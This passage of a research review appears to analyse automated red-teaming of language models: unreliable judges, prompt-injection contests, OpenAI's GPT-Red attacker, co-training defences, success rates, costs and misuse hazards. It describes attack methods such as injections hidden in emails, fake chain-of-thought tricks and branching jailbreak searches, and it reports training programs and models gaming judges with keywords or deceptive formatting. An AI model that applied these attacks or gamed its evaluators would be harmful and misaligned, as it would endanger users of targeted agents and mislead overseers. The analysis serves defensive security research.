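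A rubric can also have its own weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that revised another model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores to answers containing certain keywords, so the program put them into every answer, which raised the score without improving the content.

### Panels, better judges and human audits

Adding judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but were still often wrong. The researchers also measured how often each of the four judges was right about replies that the other three had all misjudged. For three of the judges, this was only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

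*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested panels drawn from six judges against targets that return fake successes. The panels were harder to mislead, but only because they also missed more real successes. An attacker trained with a very strict panel may therefore receive too few rewards to learn from.

A more capable judge may be a better use of resources. In *RLSR* (2025), a study of mathematical tasks, models in training quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted these tricks. Mathematical answers are easier to check than most harmful answers, so the advantage may be smaller in red teaming.

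Another option is to drop the requests that are hardest to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only 41 of its 100 requests. This makes the measurements more reliable, but an attacker trained only on such requests would get no practice at finding subtler harms.

Human audits are still the most direct way to check whether the successes are real. A developer could take a random sample of 100 rewarded attacks from each stage of training and have people read the replies. If 80 were real, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem. It makes sense to focus on rewarded attacks because training reinforces any that were rewarded by mistake.

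The judge needs repeated audits, not just one at the start, because the attacker keeps changing what it sends. Each audit also needs a sample separate from the one used to adjust the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports an example from another field in which a judge agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Checking what the target did

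Prompt-injection tests can often avoid these problems by checking what the agent did instead of judging its answer. If the goal is to make an agent send a certain email, a program can check the simulated outbox for the right message and recipient. The agent can't satisfy this check by sounding harmful, quoting the attack or claiming to have sent the email, so the easiest way for an attacker to earn the reward is usually to cause the failure being tested.

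*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) uses a software crash to explain the advantage of checking an independent record of what happened. The operating system detects the crash directly, so a tester doesn't have to rely on the crashed program's output. Searching a reply for a certain phrase is a much weaker check, because the target wrote the text and a refusal may contain the same phrase. Automating a check therefore doesn't help much if the program only reads what the target wrote.

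In one NVIDIA experiment, the attacker had to make the target put personal data into a web link, where an outsider could collect it. The detector checked for a link with the right form. Many successful attacks produced a link with only a placeholder in place of the data, because the target had no personal data to leak. A stronger test would give the target a made-up secret and check whether an outside server received it.

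Judges also make fewer mistakes when they have to look for a specific effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, compared two such judges with human readers of the agents' activity records. The judges agreed with the readers in 94% and 98% of cases, in samples split evenly between reported successes and failures. In every disagreement, the judge reported a success that the human reader rejected, so about 12% and 4% of the reported successes were wrong. A program that checked the effects directly might have avoided these errors.

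Action checks still depend on how well the developer has set up the test. An attack may succeed only because the simulation gives the attacker more control than an outsider would have, so OpenAI checks whether GPT-Red's attacks obey the rules of each scenario. Whether an action counts as a failure also depends on what the user wanted. Deleting a folder is a failure if the model was following instructions on a malicious web page, but not if the user asked for it.

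A program can't easily detect many kinds of harm, including replies that humiliate someone, make propaganda more persuasive or give working weapon instructions, and testing the instructions could be dangerous. Even malware is hard to identify, since an administrator and a thief may use similar code. Attackers trained to find such failures still depend on a judge's opinion, so their success rates need more human checking than those of attackers trained to make an agent send an email, which a program can confirm.

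## Trained attackers compared with people, and the models trained against them

Prompt injection allows the clearest comparison of people with machines, because a program can check most successes. Two large comparisons seem to disagree. In 2025, people beat every defence they attacked in a public contest, while an automated search succeeded in only 69% of the cases researchers used to compare the two. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

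### What the 84% and the 13% measure

The people in OpenAI's comparison were contestants in the Indirect Prompt InjectionArena, which Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The prizes totaled $40,000.

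In each of the 41 scenarios, the contestant controls one piece of text that an AI agent will read. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant writes the body of a marketing email in the inbox. The goal is to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Contestants can see the conversation so far and know which action the agent has to take, information real attackers usually lack. In most scenarios, a program checks whether the agent took the action, and a language model checks that the agent's final reply doesn't reveal the attack.

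People's success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low, but people tried repeatedly and beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

OpenAI later recreated the contest. It removed the human attack from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one, with GPT-5.1 as the target. This produced the 84% and 13% figures.

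The 13% is hard to reconcile with the contest's results. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the smallest share for any of the 13 models, so they must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least that share. The 13% can't be their success rate per attempt either, because that was at most 8.5% for any model. OpenAI's announcement describes the two numbers as shares of scenarios, while its technical paper describes them as average success rates.

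One possible explanation is that OpenAI reran recorded human attacks and averaged the results. Dziemian and colleagues had collected 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, many of which contestants had written for other models. When they reran these attacks on every model, success rates ranged from 2.5% to 53%, so 13% for GPT-5.1 would be unsurprising. If OpenAI did something similar, it compared GPT-Red's finished attacks with typical human attacks instead of the best ones. Counting every scenario that at least one person beat would give people a success rate of at least 35%, and GPT-Red's lead would be at most about 2.4 to 1 instead of more than 6 to 1.

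### How equal the conditions were

GPT-5.1 was added to the contest late. People probably had about a week to attack it and made fewer than 9,000 attempts, the lowest number for any model. OpenAI doesn't say how many trial runs GPT-Red had in each scenario, but it succeeded more often with more runs. More time would probably have helped people too, since their successes rose roughly in line with their attempts until the contest ended.

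GPT-Red could also learn more from each failure. Contestants saw the agent's response and could then ask for a verdict. GPT-Red's trial runs can also return token probabilities and feedback from judges. It can write a program that tests many versions of an attack at once, while contestants typed their attacks into a web page.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started as, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without trial runs on the target, and did much better with trial runs. The contestants could also test their attacks, so it would be surprising if their best work were only as good as GPT-5.5's untested attacks. This is another reason to doubt that the 13% represents their best work.

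The incentives also differed. The prize money averaged $86 per contestant, and contestants could leave a difficult model or scenario for an easier one, while GPT-Red had to attempt every scenario. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, possibly including GPT-5.1, although the scenarios were new to it. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the site gave the models made-up names.

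It is also unclear whether OpenAI's copy kept all the contest's rules. The contest ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, so a recorded attack could be less effective against a version that reasons. The contest also required most attacks to stay hidden from the user. On Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also passed the check on the agent's reply, so an attacker that didn't have to hide its work would have a much easier task.

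Even with these differences, GPT-Red is probably much better than a typical contestant at writing an injection for a given scenario. It may even be better than all the contestants combined were in the time they had. But OpenAI cautions in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. The test couldn't measure this ability, because the organisers had already chosen the agent's task, where the hidden text would go and the harmful goal.

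The contest also provides evidence that people are inventive. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, and the one with the highest success rate was the fake chain of thought, which OpenAI presented as a discovery by an early version of GPT-Red. Contestants used it in 13,878 attacks, of which 4.3% succeeded. People were therefore using it widely by late 2025, whether or not they found it before GPT-Red did.

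### Why the crowd won in 2025

More than 500 people took part in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran for *The Attacker Moves Second*. Together, they beat all 40 challenges, which used ten models and five defences. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, and an automated check showed whether they had succeeded. The person with the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, which gave people a reason to attempt even the hardest ones.

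On these agent tasks, Nasr and colleagues compared people with a search program, not a trained attacker model. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attacks, another model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the promising ones. The model's weights never change. The researchers did train attackers by reinforcement learning, but used them on other tests, where no people competed. The 2025 result is therefore that a crowd beat an untrained search, which doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that a heavily trained attacker did better than people a year later.

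The two studies also count human success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a challenge as a human success if anyone in the crowd beat it. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of beating a challenge, at least one of them would succeed 99.3% of the time. A program with a 69% success rate would score lower than this crowd, even though it would be far better than any single member.

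Real contestants differ widely in skill, so a crowd is also valuable for the few exceptional attackers it may include. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four each came from a single contestant, and the most general one worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Developers can get some of the same benefit by combining attacker models. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark with 21 scenarios, reports that three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. It also shows that attackers gain from seeing the target's responses. Their success rate was at most 1% when only their first message counted, but between 8.3% and 19.0% when they had 15 rounds. No published test appears to compare GPT-Red with a varied group of attacker models, or with a crowd that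 has the same tools and feedback.

### Training on fixed attacks and on changing ones

A developer can use successful attacks as training examples whether they come from people or machines. The harder problem is making the model resist attacks from anyone else. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences whose makers had trained models on collections of attacks:

| Defence | Purpose | Success rate of new attacks |
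|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Resisting jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Resisting prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Resisting prompt injections in agent tasks | 96% |

MetaSecAlign had failed against only 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, so its developers had good reason to think it worked. The search program generated the new attacks on MetaSecAlign, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning generated those on the other two. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks on the current version of the model. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

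This is a good argument for co-training, but Data Sentinel, another defence in the study, suggests a limit. Its makers trained a detector to catch injections designed to evade it, and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues then trained a new attacker, which got past the detector in every case and made the model it protected do a different task with over 80% accuracy. The detector had been trained against an adaptive attacker, but not one that attacked in this way.

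OpenAI tested co-training more directly in one of the smaller experiments that preceded GPT-Red. It trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Self-play produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. The result is more convincing because the tests used attacks kept out of training. However, five of the six test sets that OpenAI describes for this kind of injection came from its own automated attackers, and only one came from people outside the company.

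Other researchers have also trained attacker and defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual approach, in which attack and defence are separate steps, as reactive. It proposes Self-RedTeam, which uses self-play. AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as a non-cooperative game, in which each player pursues its own reward. OpenAI counts Self-RedTeam among the work most similar to GPT-Red and says GPT-Red's main advance is a much wider range of tasks and attack goals.

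Training against a stronger attacker does not necessarily produce a stronger defender. In the PIPETTE experiments, PISmith was a stronger attacker than RL-Hammer, but training against it usually produced the weaker defender. Developers therefore have to test the defender itself, preferably against attacks from several unrelated sources.

### GPT-5.6 and its own attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's tests, Sol, the most capable version, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which users type in themselves. Indirect injections, which are hidden in outside content, succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

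Both figures are weak evidence of how Sol would do against other attackers, partly because GPT-Red finished its training before OpenAI used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 could therefore learn the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had no training against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still revise an attack during a test, but a determined outsider could also train an attacker against GPT-5.6. The title *The Attacker Moves Second* refers to this order, in which the attacker adapts to a finished defender, and it is the more realistic one for a model that anyone can query.

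A narrow attacker can also make a small improvement look large. Suppose 90% of an attacker's injections use one trick, the rest use others, and each trick works half the time. If training the target model stops the common trick completely and does nothing about the rest, the attacker's success rate falls from 50% to 5%, but a person who prefers the other tricks will still succeed half the time.

OpenAI tried to make some of its tests harder than the training. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some sets of tasks out of training, along with all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of the protection carried over, but the scores are far below what a customer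 might expect from the 0.05% failure rate. OpenAI notes that errors and ambiguities in the tests sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

OpenAI also reran the recorded human attacks from the 2025 contest. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is a useful check because people wrote the attacks and OpenAI kept them out of training. But the attacks targeted older models, so no contestant could adapt to GPT-5.6's defences.

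### What outside tests found

More recent attacks had more success. In July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, apparently Gray Swan's. The passage in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, seems to come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and had a reason to publicise it. The table sets these results beside OpenAI's own tests:

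| Model | Success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | Benchmark success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. Luna did best against GPT-Red but worst on the benchmark, where attackers beat it more than twice as often as they beat Sol. The differences in GPT-Red's column are small and might be due to chance, and the two columns count attempts differently. Even so, anyone who chose the model most resistant to GPT-Red would have picked the one that the benchmark's attackers beat most often.

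The benchmark also shows little progress from GPT-5.5 to Sol, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.8% and 20.0%. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the whole programme. It does suggest that the latest and most expensive attacker added little protection against these attacks. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was only 2.0%, so a model can strongly resist outside attacks without training with GPT-Red.

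Some known attacks also still worked on models that had trained against a much more sophisticated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of injections that arrive through web searches and other tools. Sol resisted 91.0% of them and Luna 89.7%, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.6 also did not become clearly better at resisting jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several messages, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still revising these tests and treats the results as provisional. The results are plausible, though, because GPT-Red was trained much less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections. Learning to distrust a command in an email may not help a model much in recognising a harmful request from its user.

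### One attempt or many

Success rates per attempt can make a model seem safer than it is, since an attacker can usually try again. OpenAI calculates GPT-Red's rate by dividing its successes by all its queries to the target, including early drafts that it later improves, so a rate of 3.77% doesn't mean that GPT-Red fails in 96% of scenarios.

Repeated attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are easy and others almost impossible. If they were independent, a 3.77% chance per attempt would give a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. With independent attempts, the success rate within 15 attempts would have been 38%, but it was 20.0%. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who keeps trying can do, and a developer should measure repeated attempts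 directly.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 was also the most resistant model in the 2025 contest, where 0.5% of human attempts on it succeeded. The tests had different tasks and rules, but the large gap suggests that the average success rate of contestants' attempts is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

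### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued training against automated attackers for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections in the GPT-Red tests and 99.79% of indirect ones. Indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, about one-eighteenth of the 3.77% rate against Sol.

Astra also did better than Sol on attacks from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan tested it with 1,810 attacks from its public 2026 contests, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Schneier's lower figure for Sol probably comes from a different version of the test. These results are stronger evidence of general progress than the GPT-Red scores, because OpenAI did not run the contests.

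The improvement was much smaller on Gray Swan's test than on OpenAI's. Gray Swan counted 15 attempts instead of one, which explains some but not most of the difference. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to a drop from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt, which is 3.5-fold, compared with 18-fold on OpenAI's test. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training, because Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

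Gray Swan's test also has a weakness, because its attacks were fixed before Astra's release and nobody adapted them to Astra's responses. Such collections may also include many attacks that work only on weaker models. In the 2025 contest, none of the attacks collected against one vulnerable open model worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. A better test would have skilled people attack Astra for several weeks, with prizes for each scenario and full feedback.

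For jailbreaks, OpenAI did test Astra with attackers that it had not used in training. One wrote half the prompts in each fixed test, and others held conversations with Astra, changing their approach in response. OpenAI says these conversational attackers were quite different from those in training and that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. Such tests are the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI ran them and chose the attackers, so they don't replace a test by outsiders.

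### The cost in refused requests

A robustness score means little without a measure of how useful the model remains. GPT-Red's self-play and AdvGRPO both reward defenders for being useful as well as for resisting attacks, but the trained models may still refuse when they shouldn't.

OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities unaffected, and that the model did not gain its robustness by refusing legitimate requests. The company built tests for unnecessary refusals but gives no figures with the claim. It also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. This shows that a developer can improve safety and helpfulness at once, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training against attackers, because Astra differs from those models in many other ways.

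Tests of refusals may miss a side effect of training a model against prompt injection. Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as the setup steps on a software project's web page. A model that has learned to distrust all such instructions might skip a step without refusing anything. To detect this, a developer could give the model pairs of similar documents, one with instructions the user wants followed and one with an injection, and measure how often it follows the former and ignores the latter.

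Separate detectors have a similar problem. Many of the injections that got past them in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked like ordinary workplace messages, such as a note about company policy on rescheduling meetings. A detector strict enough to catch these would also block many legitimate messages, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

Safeguards outside the model may also make a product less useful. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of legitimate users. It lets users retry blocked requests with a less capable model. Testing the model alone would miss these interruptions.

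## How much a trained attacker would help someone who means harm

Anyone can download a capable language model and tell it to write attacks, and many attack methods are public. A trained attacker matters to an offender only if it achieves something these can't. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference:

$$\text{added help} = P(\text{success with the trained attacker}) - P(\text{success with the best public alternative})$$

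Comparing the two success rates requires the same target, goal and number of tries. A trained attacker that succeeds 90% of the time adds little if a free model with a good prompt succeeds 85% of the time.

How much a trained attacker helps can depend heavily on the number of tries. Suppose a free model's attacks work 2% of the time, a trained attacker's work 60% of the time, and tries are independent. Within 200 tries, the free model has a 98% chance of at least one success, so the trained attacker adds almost nothing. If the provider bans the account after five tries, the free model's chance drops to 10%, while the trained attacker's is 99%.

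### What attack training adds

The most realistic test is GPT-Red's attack on Vendy, the vending-machine agent, in which it achieved all three of its malicious goals. OpenAI says GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely mirrored the real system, and that it could see which tools the simulated agent used. Few people who mean harm would have such a simulation, although someone could build one for a product they can buy. OpenAI doesn't report how an untrained model did on Vendy, so the test doesn't show how much GPT-Red's training helped. The comparison with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks is better evidence of that. GPT-Red solved more of the tasks and used fewer tokens.

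Much smaller models can also learn to attack commercial ones. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, which trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short strings that a program adds to a ready-made prompt injection. Nearly every string fails at first, so AutoInject has a second model compare each new string with the best so far and estimate which is more likely to work, which lets the first model learn even from failures.

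AutoInject succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash on 58% of 949 combinations of a user's task and a malicious goal, compared with 24% for the best ready-made injection. Against GPT-5 nano, the figures were 11% and 2%. Some of AutoInject's lead may come from trying more often, since it had up to 260 tries at each combination, while a ready-made injection is one fixed text.

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker to talk an AI agent into misusing its tools. Their attacker, Slingshot, started as an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and had no human attacks to copy. Both projects also tested the same model without attack training, which gives a more direct measure of what the training added:

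| Attacker and target | Without attack training | With attack training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject on GPT-4.1 nano | 88.3% | 97.7% |
| AutoInject on GPT-5 nano | 19.4% | 36.6% |
| Slingshot on Qwen2.5 32B, its training target | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Slingshot on DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Slingshot on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Slingshot on GPT-5 nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Slingshot on Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

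AutoInject's figures are the share of combinations it broke in a set of banking tasks, with up to 260 tries at each. Slingshot's figures are the share of single attempts that succeeded, and its figure for the untrained attacker comes from the better of two prompts.

Training helped most when the untrained model almost always failed and the attacker could practise on its target. Against GPT-4.1 nano, the untrained model already succeeded so often that training could add little. Slingshot's 65-point gain against its training target is partly due to the choice of tasks, since Nellessen and Kachman tested it on 41 tasks at which the untrained model had succeeded at most 6% of the time.

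The gain was smaller on most new targets, and the trained attacker did slightly worse than the untrained one against GPT-5 nano, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick. AdvGRPO's attacks transferred more reliably, though only to small models. Someone who downloads a trained attacker could therefore gain a lot, a little or nothing, depending on the target.

The gain from training can be large when an offender has few tries. Against its training target, Slingshot had an 80% chance of success within ten attempts, compared with 15% for the untrained model.

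These comparisons have two weaknesses as measures of added help. The untrained models were small Qwen models from 2024, and an offender in late 2026 can use much better ones. The attackers also learned after each try whether it had worked. Someone who plants an injection in a stranger's inbox might find out only if the money or data arrives.

### What the training costs

Training a small attacker is cheap:

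| Attacker | Parameters | Reported cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject | 1.5 billion | Up to 1.5 hours on one graphics card for each combination |
| Slingshot | 7 billion | 156 hours of time on A100 GPUs |
| CoFiBreak | 8 billion | About $24 in API fees, plus the use of four B200 GPUs |
| Tava's attacker | 14 billion | One A100 GPU per run, for an unstated time |
| GPT-Red | Not public | As much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs |

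At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, Slingshot's run would cost about $310. CoFiBreak's $24 leaves out the cost of using four expensive data-centre GPUs, because Song and colleagues don't say how long they used them. The figures probably leave out the researchers' time and most of their failed experiments. An offender could avoid much of that work by using published code, such as the code Chen and colleagues have released for AutoInject.

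Slingshot trained against an open model that its developers could run themselves, so no provider could notice thousands of attacks and ban an account. AutoInject can also prepare its strings on one model and use them on another, but success rates vary widely. In one test, strings learned on GPT-5 nano worked 45% of the time against GPT-4o mini and under 2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, with more varied tasks, they worked 48% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

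If someone who means harm can get a similar attacker for a few hundred dollars, withholding one small model barely hinders them. This argument doesn't apply to GPT-Red, which few groups could afford to copy. The cheap attackers also did best mostly against small or old targets, so their low cost is weak evidence of what an attacker that reliably beats the newest agents would cost.

### What public models can already do

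Some public models attack well when given only written instructions. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which plan in private before they answer. The attackers received their goals in their instructions and then talked to each of nine targets for up to ten turns.

The study's overall success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of an attacker with a target produced an answer with the highest possible harm score. The results for individual targets are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one such answer on 90% of the requests and GPT-4o on 61%, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so on only two of the 70.

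Some public models are poor attackers. When Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, only 4 of 900 replies from the targets got the highest harm score. Qwen3 235B, one of the four reasoning models, also mostly failed because it kept revealing its tactics to the target. But someone who means harm can easily try several models and keep the best.

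DialTree's trained attacker did much better against Claude 4 Sonnet, achieving 71% of its goals. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Hagendorff and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from training.

Public attackers also improve as general models do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusals from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, then tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's.

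Each better open model gives offenders a better attacker without any attack training, so a trained attacker's lead over the public alternatives will probably shrink unless its owner keeps updating it. But general ability doesn't replace attack training. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, models that didn't refuse requests fell well short of a trained attacker.

More recent targets are harder, but public attackers still beat them some of the time. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used HackAgent, an open-source testing program, to send 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's models. The first round, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 later. The attackers were open Qwen models without refusals and with no training in attacking. A success counted only if at least four of five judge models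 confirmed it:

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that branches from the most promising attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated revision after each reply | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The tests of repeated revision covered only some types of harm. People checked only small samples of the successes, and the tests left out the filters and monitoring a company may add around a model.

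A free model is evidently enough for an offender who would accept any harmful answer from a long list. The branching search alone got 393 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5. An offender who needs one particular answer would fail about 19 times in 20, and running the search for more steps might not help much, since most successes came in the first step or two. A trained attacker could be most useful to this second offender, but Franco didn't test one.

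Song and colleagues compared trained and prompted attackers on Claude Opus 4.6, a fairly recent model. CoFiBreak, a trained attacker, succeeded on the first try 27.9% of the time on AdvBench, the source of its training goals, compared with 7.3% for Crescendo, a prompted attacker that escalates gradually. CoFiBreak's lead was much smaller on HarmBench goals, which it hadn't trained on, at 13.2% to 10.7% on the first try and 52.8% to 40.9% within ten tries.

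Even this smaller lead may overstate what an offender would gain from a trained attacker. Crescendo used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write its attacks. It held its conversations with GPT-4.1, and Song and colleagues then replayed them on Claude. An offender could use a newer model to write the attacks and let it respond to Claude's own replies.

On this evidence, a trained attacker helps most when the offender has a specific goal, a well-defended target and few attempts, and least when the target is weak or any harmful answer will do.

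### How quickly the help fades

A known attack can become much less effective within months. The success rate of the fake chain of thought fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about eight months later. The fixed disguises in Franco's test, most of them well known, almost never worked. A collection of old attacks is therefore of little use against the newest models, though it may still work on products that use older ones.

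A single persuasive rewrite succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against the older Fable 5. Franco used a different attacker model for the later test, which may explain part of the increase. But if Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to these rewrites, offenders may be able to reuse a type of attack that had stopped working.

How long an attacker model stays useful as developers patch their models depends on how varied its attacks are. Slingshot mostly wrote short, command-like messages of one general type, so a developer who trained against that type might make Slingshot nearly useless until someone retrained it. GPT-Red trained against many defenders that kept improving, so it would probably stay useful for longer.

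### Four separate hazards

Stolen weights are the most lasting hazard, because a thief could keep adapting the model to new patches. To steal an attacker like Tava's, a thief would need to copy only the adapter, the small set of extra weights that Tava trained for an open model. A stolen GPT-Red might do worse than it did for OpenAI, because many companies don't reveal the token probabilities that it often saw in training. The thief would also have to build simulations of the systems to attack and find enough computing power to run the model.

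Employees who misuse an attacker model face fewer obstacles than outsiders. They may already have its simulations, records of what the target did in each trial, and a list of weaknesses the company hasn't fixed. Vendy shows how valuable a good simulation can be. But an employee with access to the company's systems may have simpler ways to harm it. The attacker model would help more against other companies' products, including ones built on the employer's models.

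Anyone can copy a published attack without the attacker model or much skill. For example, one string that AutoInject found worked on 70 of the 949 combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash but on only two with GPT-5 nano, so the danger depends heavily on the target. It also falls once the developer responds. Nellessen and Kachman withhold the attacks that worked on commercial models, but they say they are releasing the trained attacker. Someone with that model could probably produce similar attacks, so withholding the text may give developers only a little extra time.

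Transcripts can cause harm even if nobody attacks a model again. If a target has given accurate instructions for something dangerous, anyone who reads the transcript has them, even if the model is later patched. Training an attacker produces many such replies. Tava's three co-training runs produced about 28,000 replies that the judge marked as harmful, and Tava keeps the attacks and replies private.

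Most of those replies probably add little to what an offender could find elsewhere, because the defender was a small model that anyone can download. Some may be inaccurate, and others may be harmless replies that the judge misclassified. The risk is greater when the target is a leading model with rare technical knowledge. Franco's tests got 3,217 confirmed harmful answers from the three Anthropic models, and the published paper quotes only the openings of a few.

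### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies documents a criminal using a trained attacker. They tested models and agents under conditions that researchers chose, so they can show what an attacker can do but not whether criminals use one. In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues described the real-world harm from jailbroken models as rather limited, but expected practical security risks to grow as models became more capable and more closely connected to other systems.

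Criminal use could also be hard to recognise. A malicious email looks much the same whether a person, an ordinary model or a trained attacker wrote it. Investigators might need the offender's computer or account records to tell which it was, so a lack of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that offenders don't use trained attackers.

Researchers could measure how much a trained attacker helps by giving it to one group of volunteers and giving another group the best public model, with the same simulated targets, time and limit on tries. Including both beginners and security professionals would be useful, because a tool that adds little for an expert might help a beginner a lot.

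The experiments measure how well the attackers attack, so they also don't show whether training a model to attack makes it misbehave in other work. OpenAI's finding that ordinary abilities were unaffected is about GPT-5.6, which was trained to resist the attacks, not GPT-Red.

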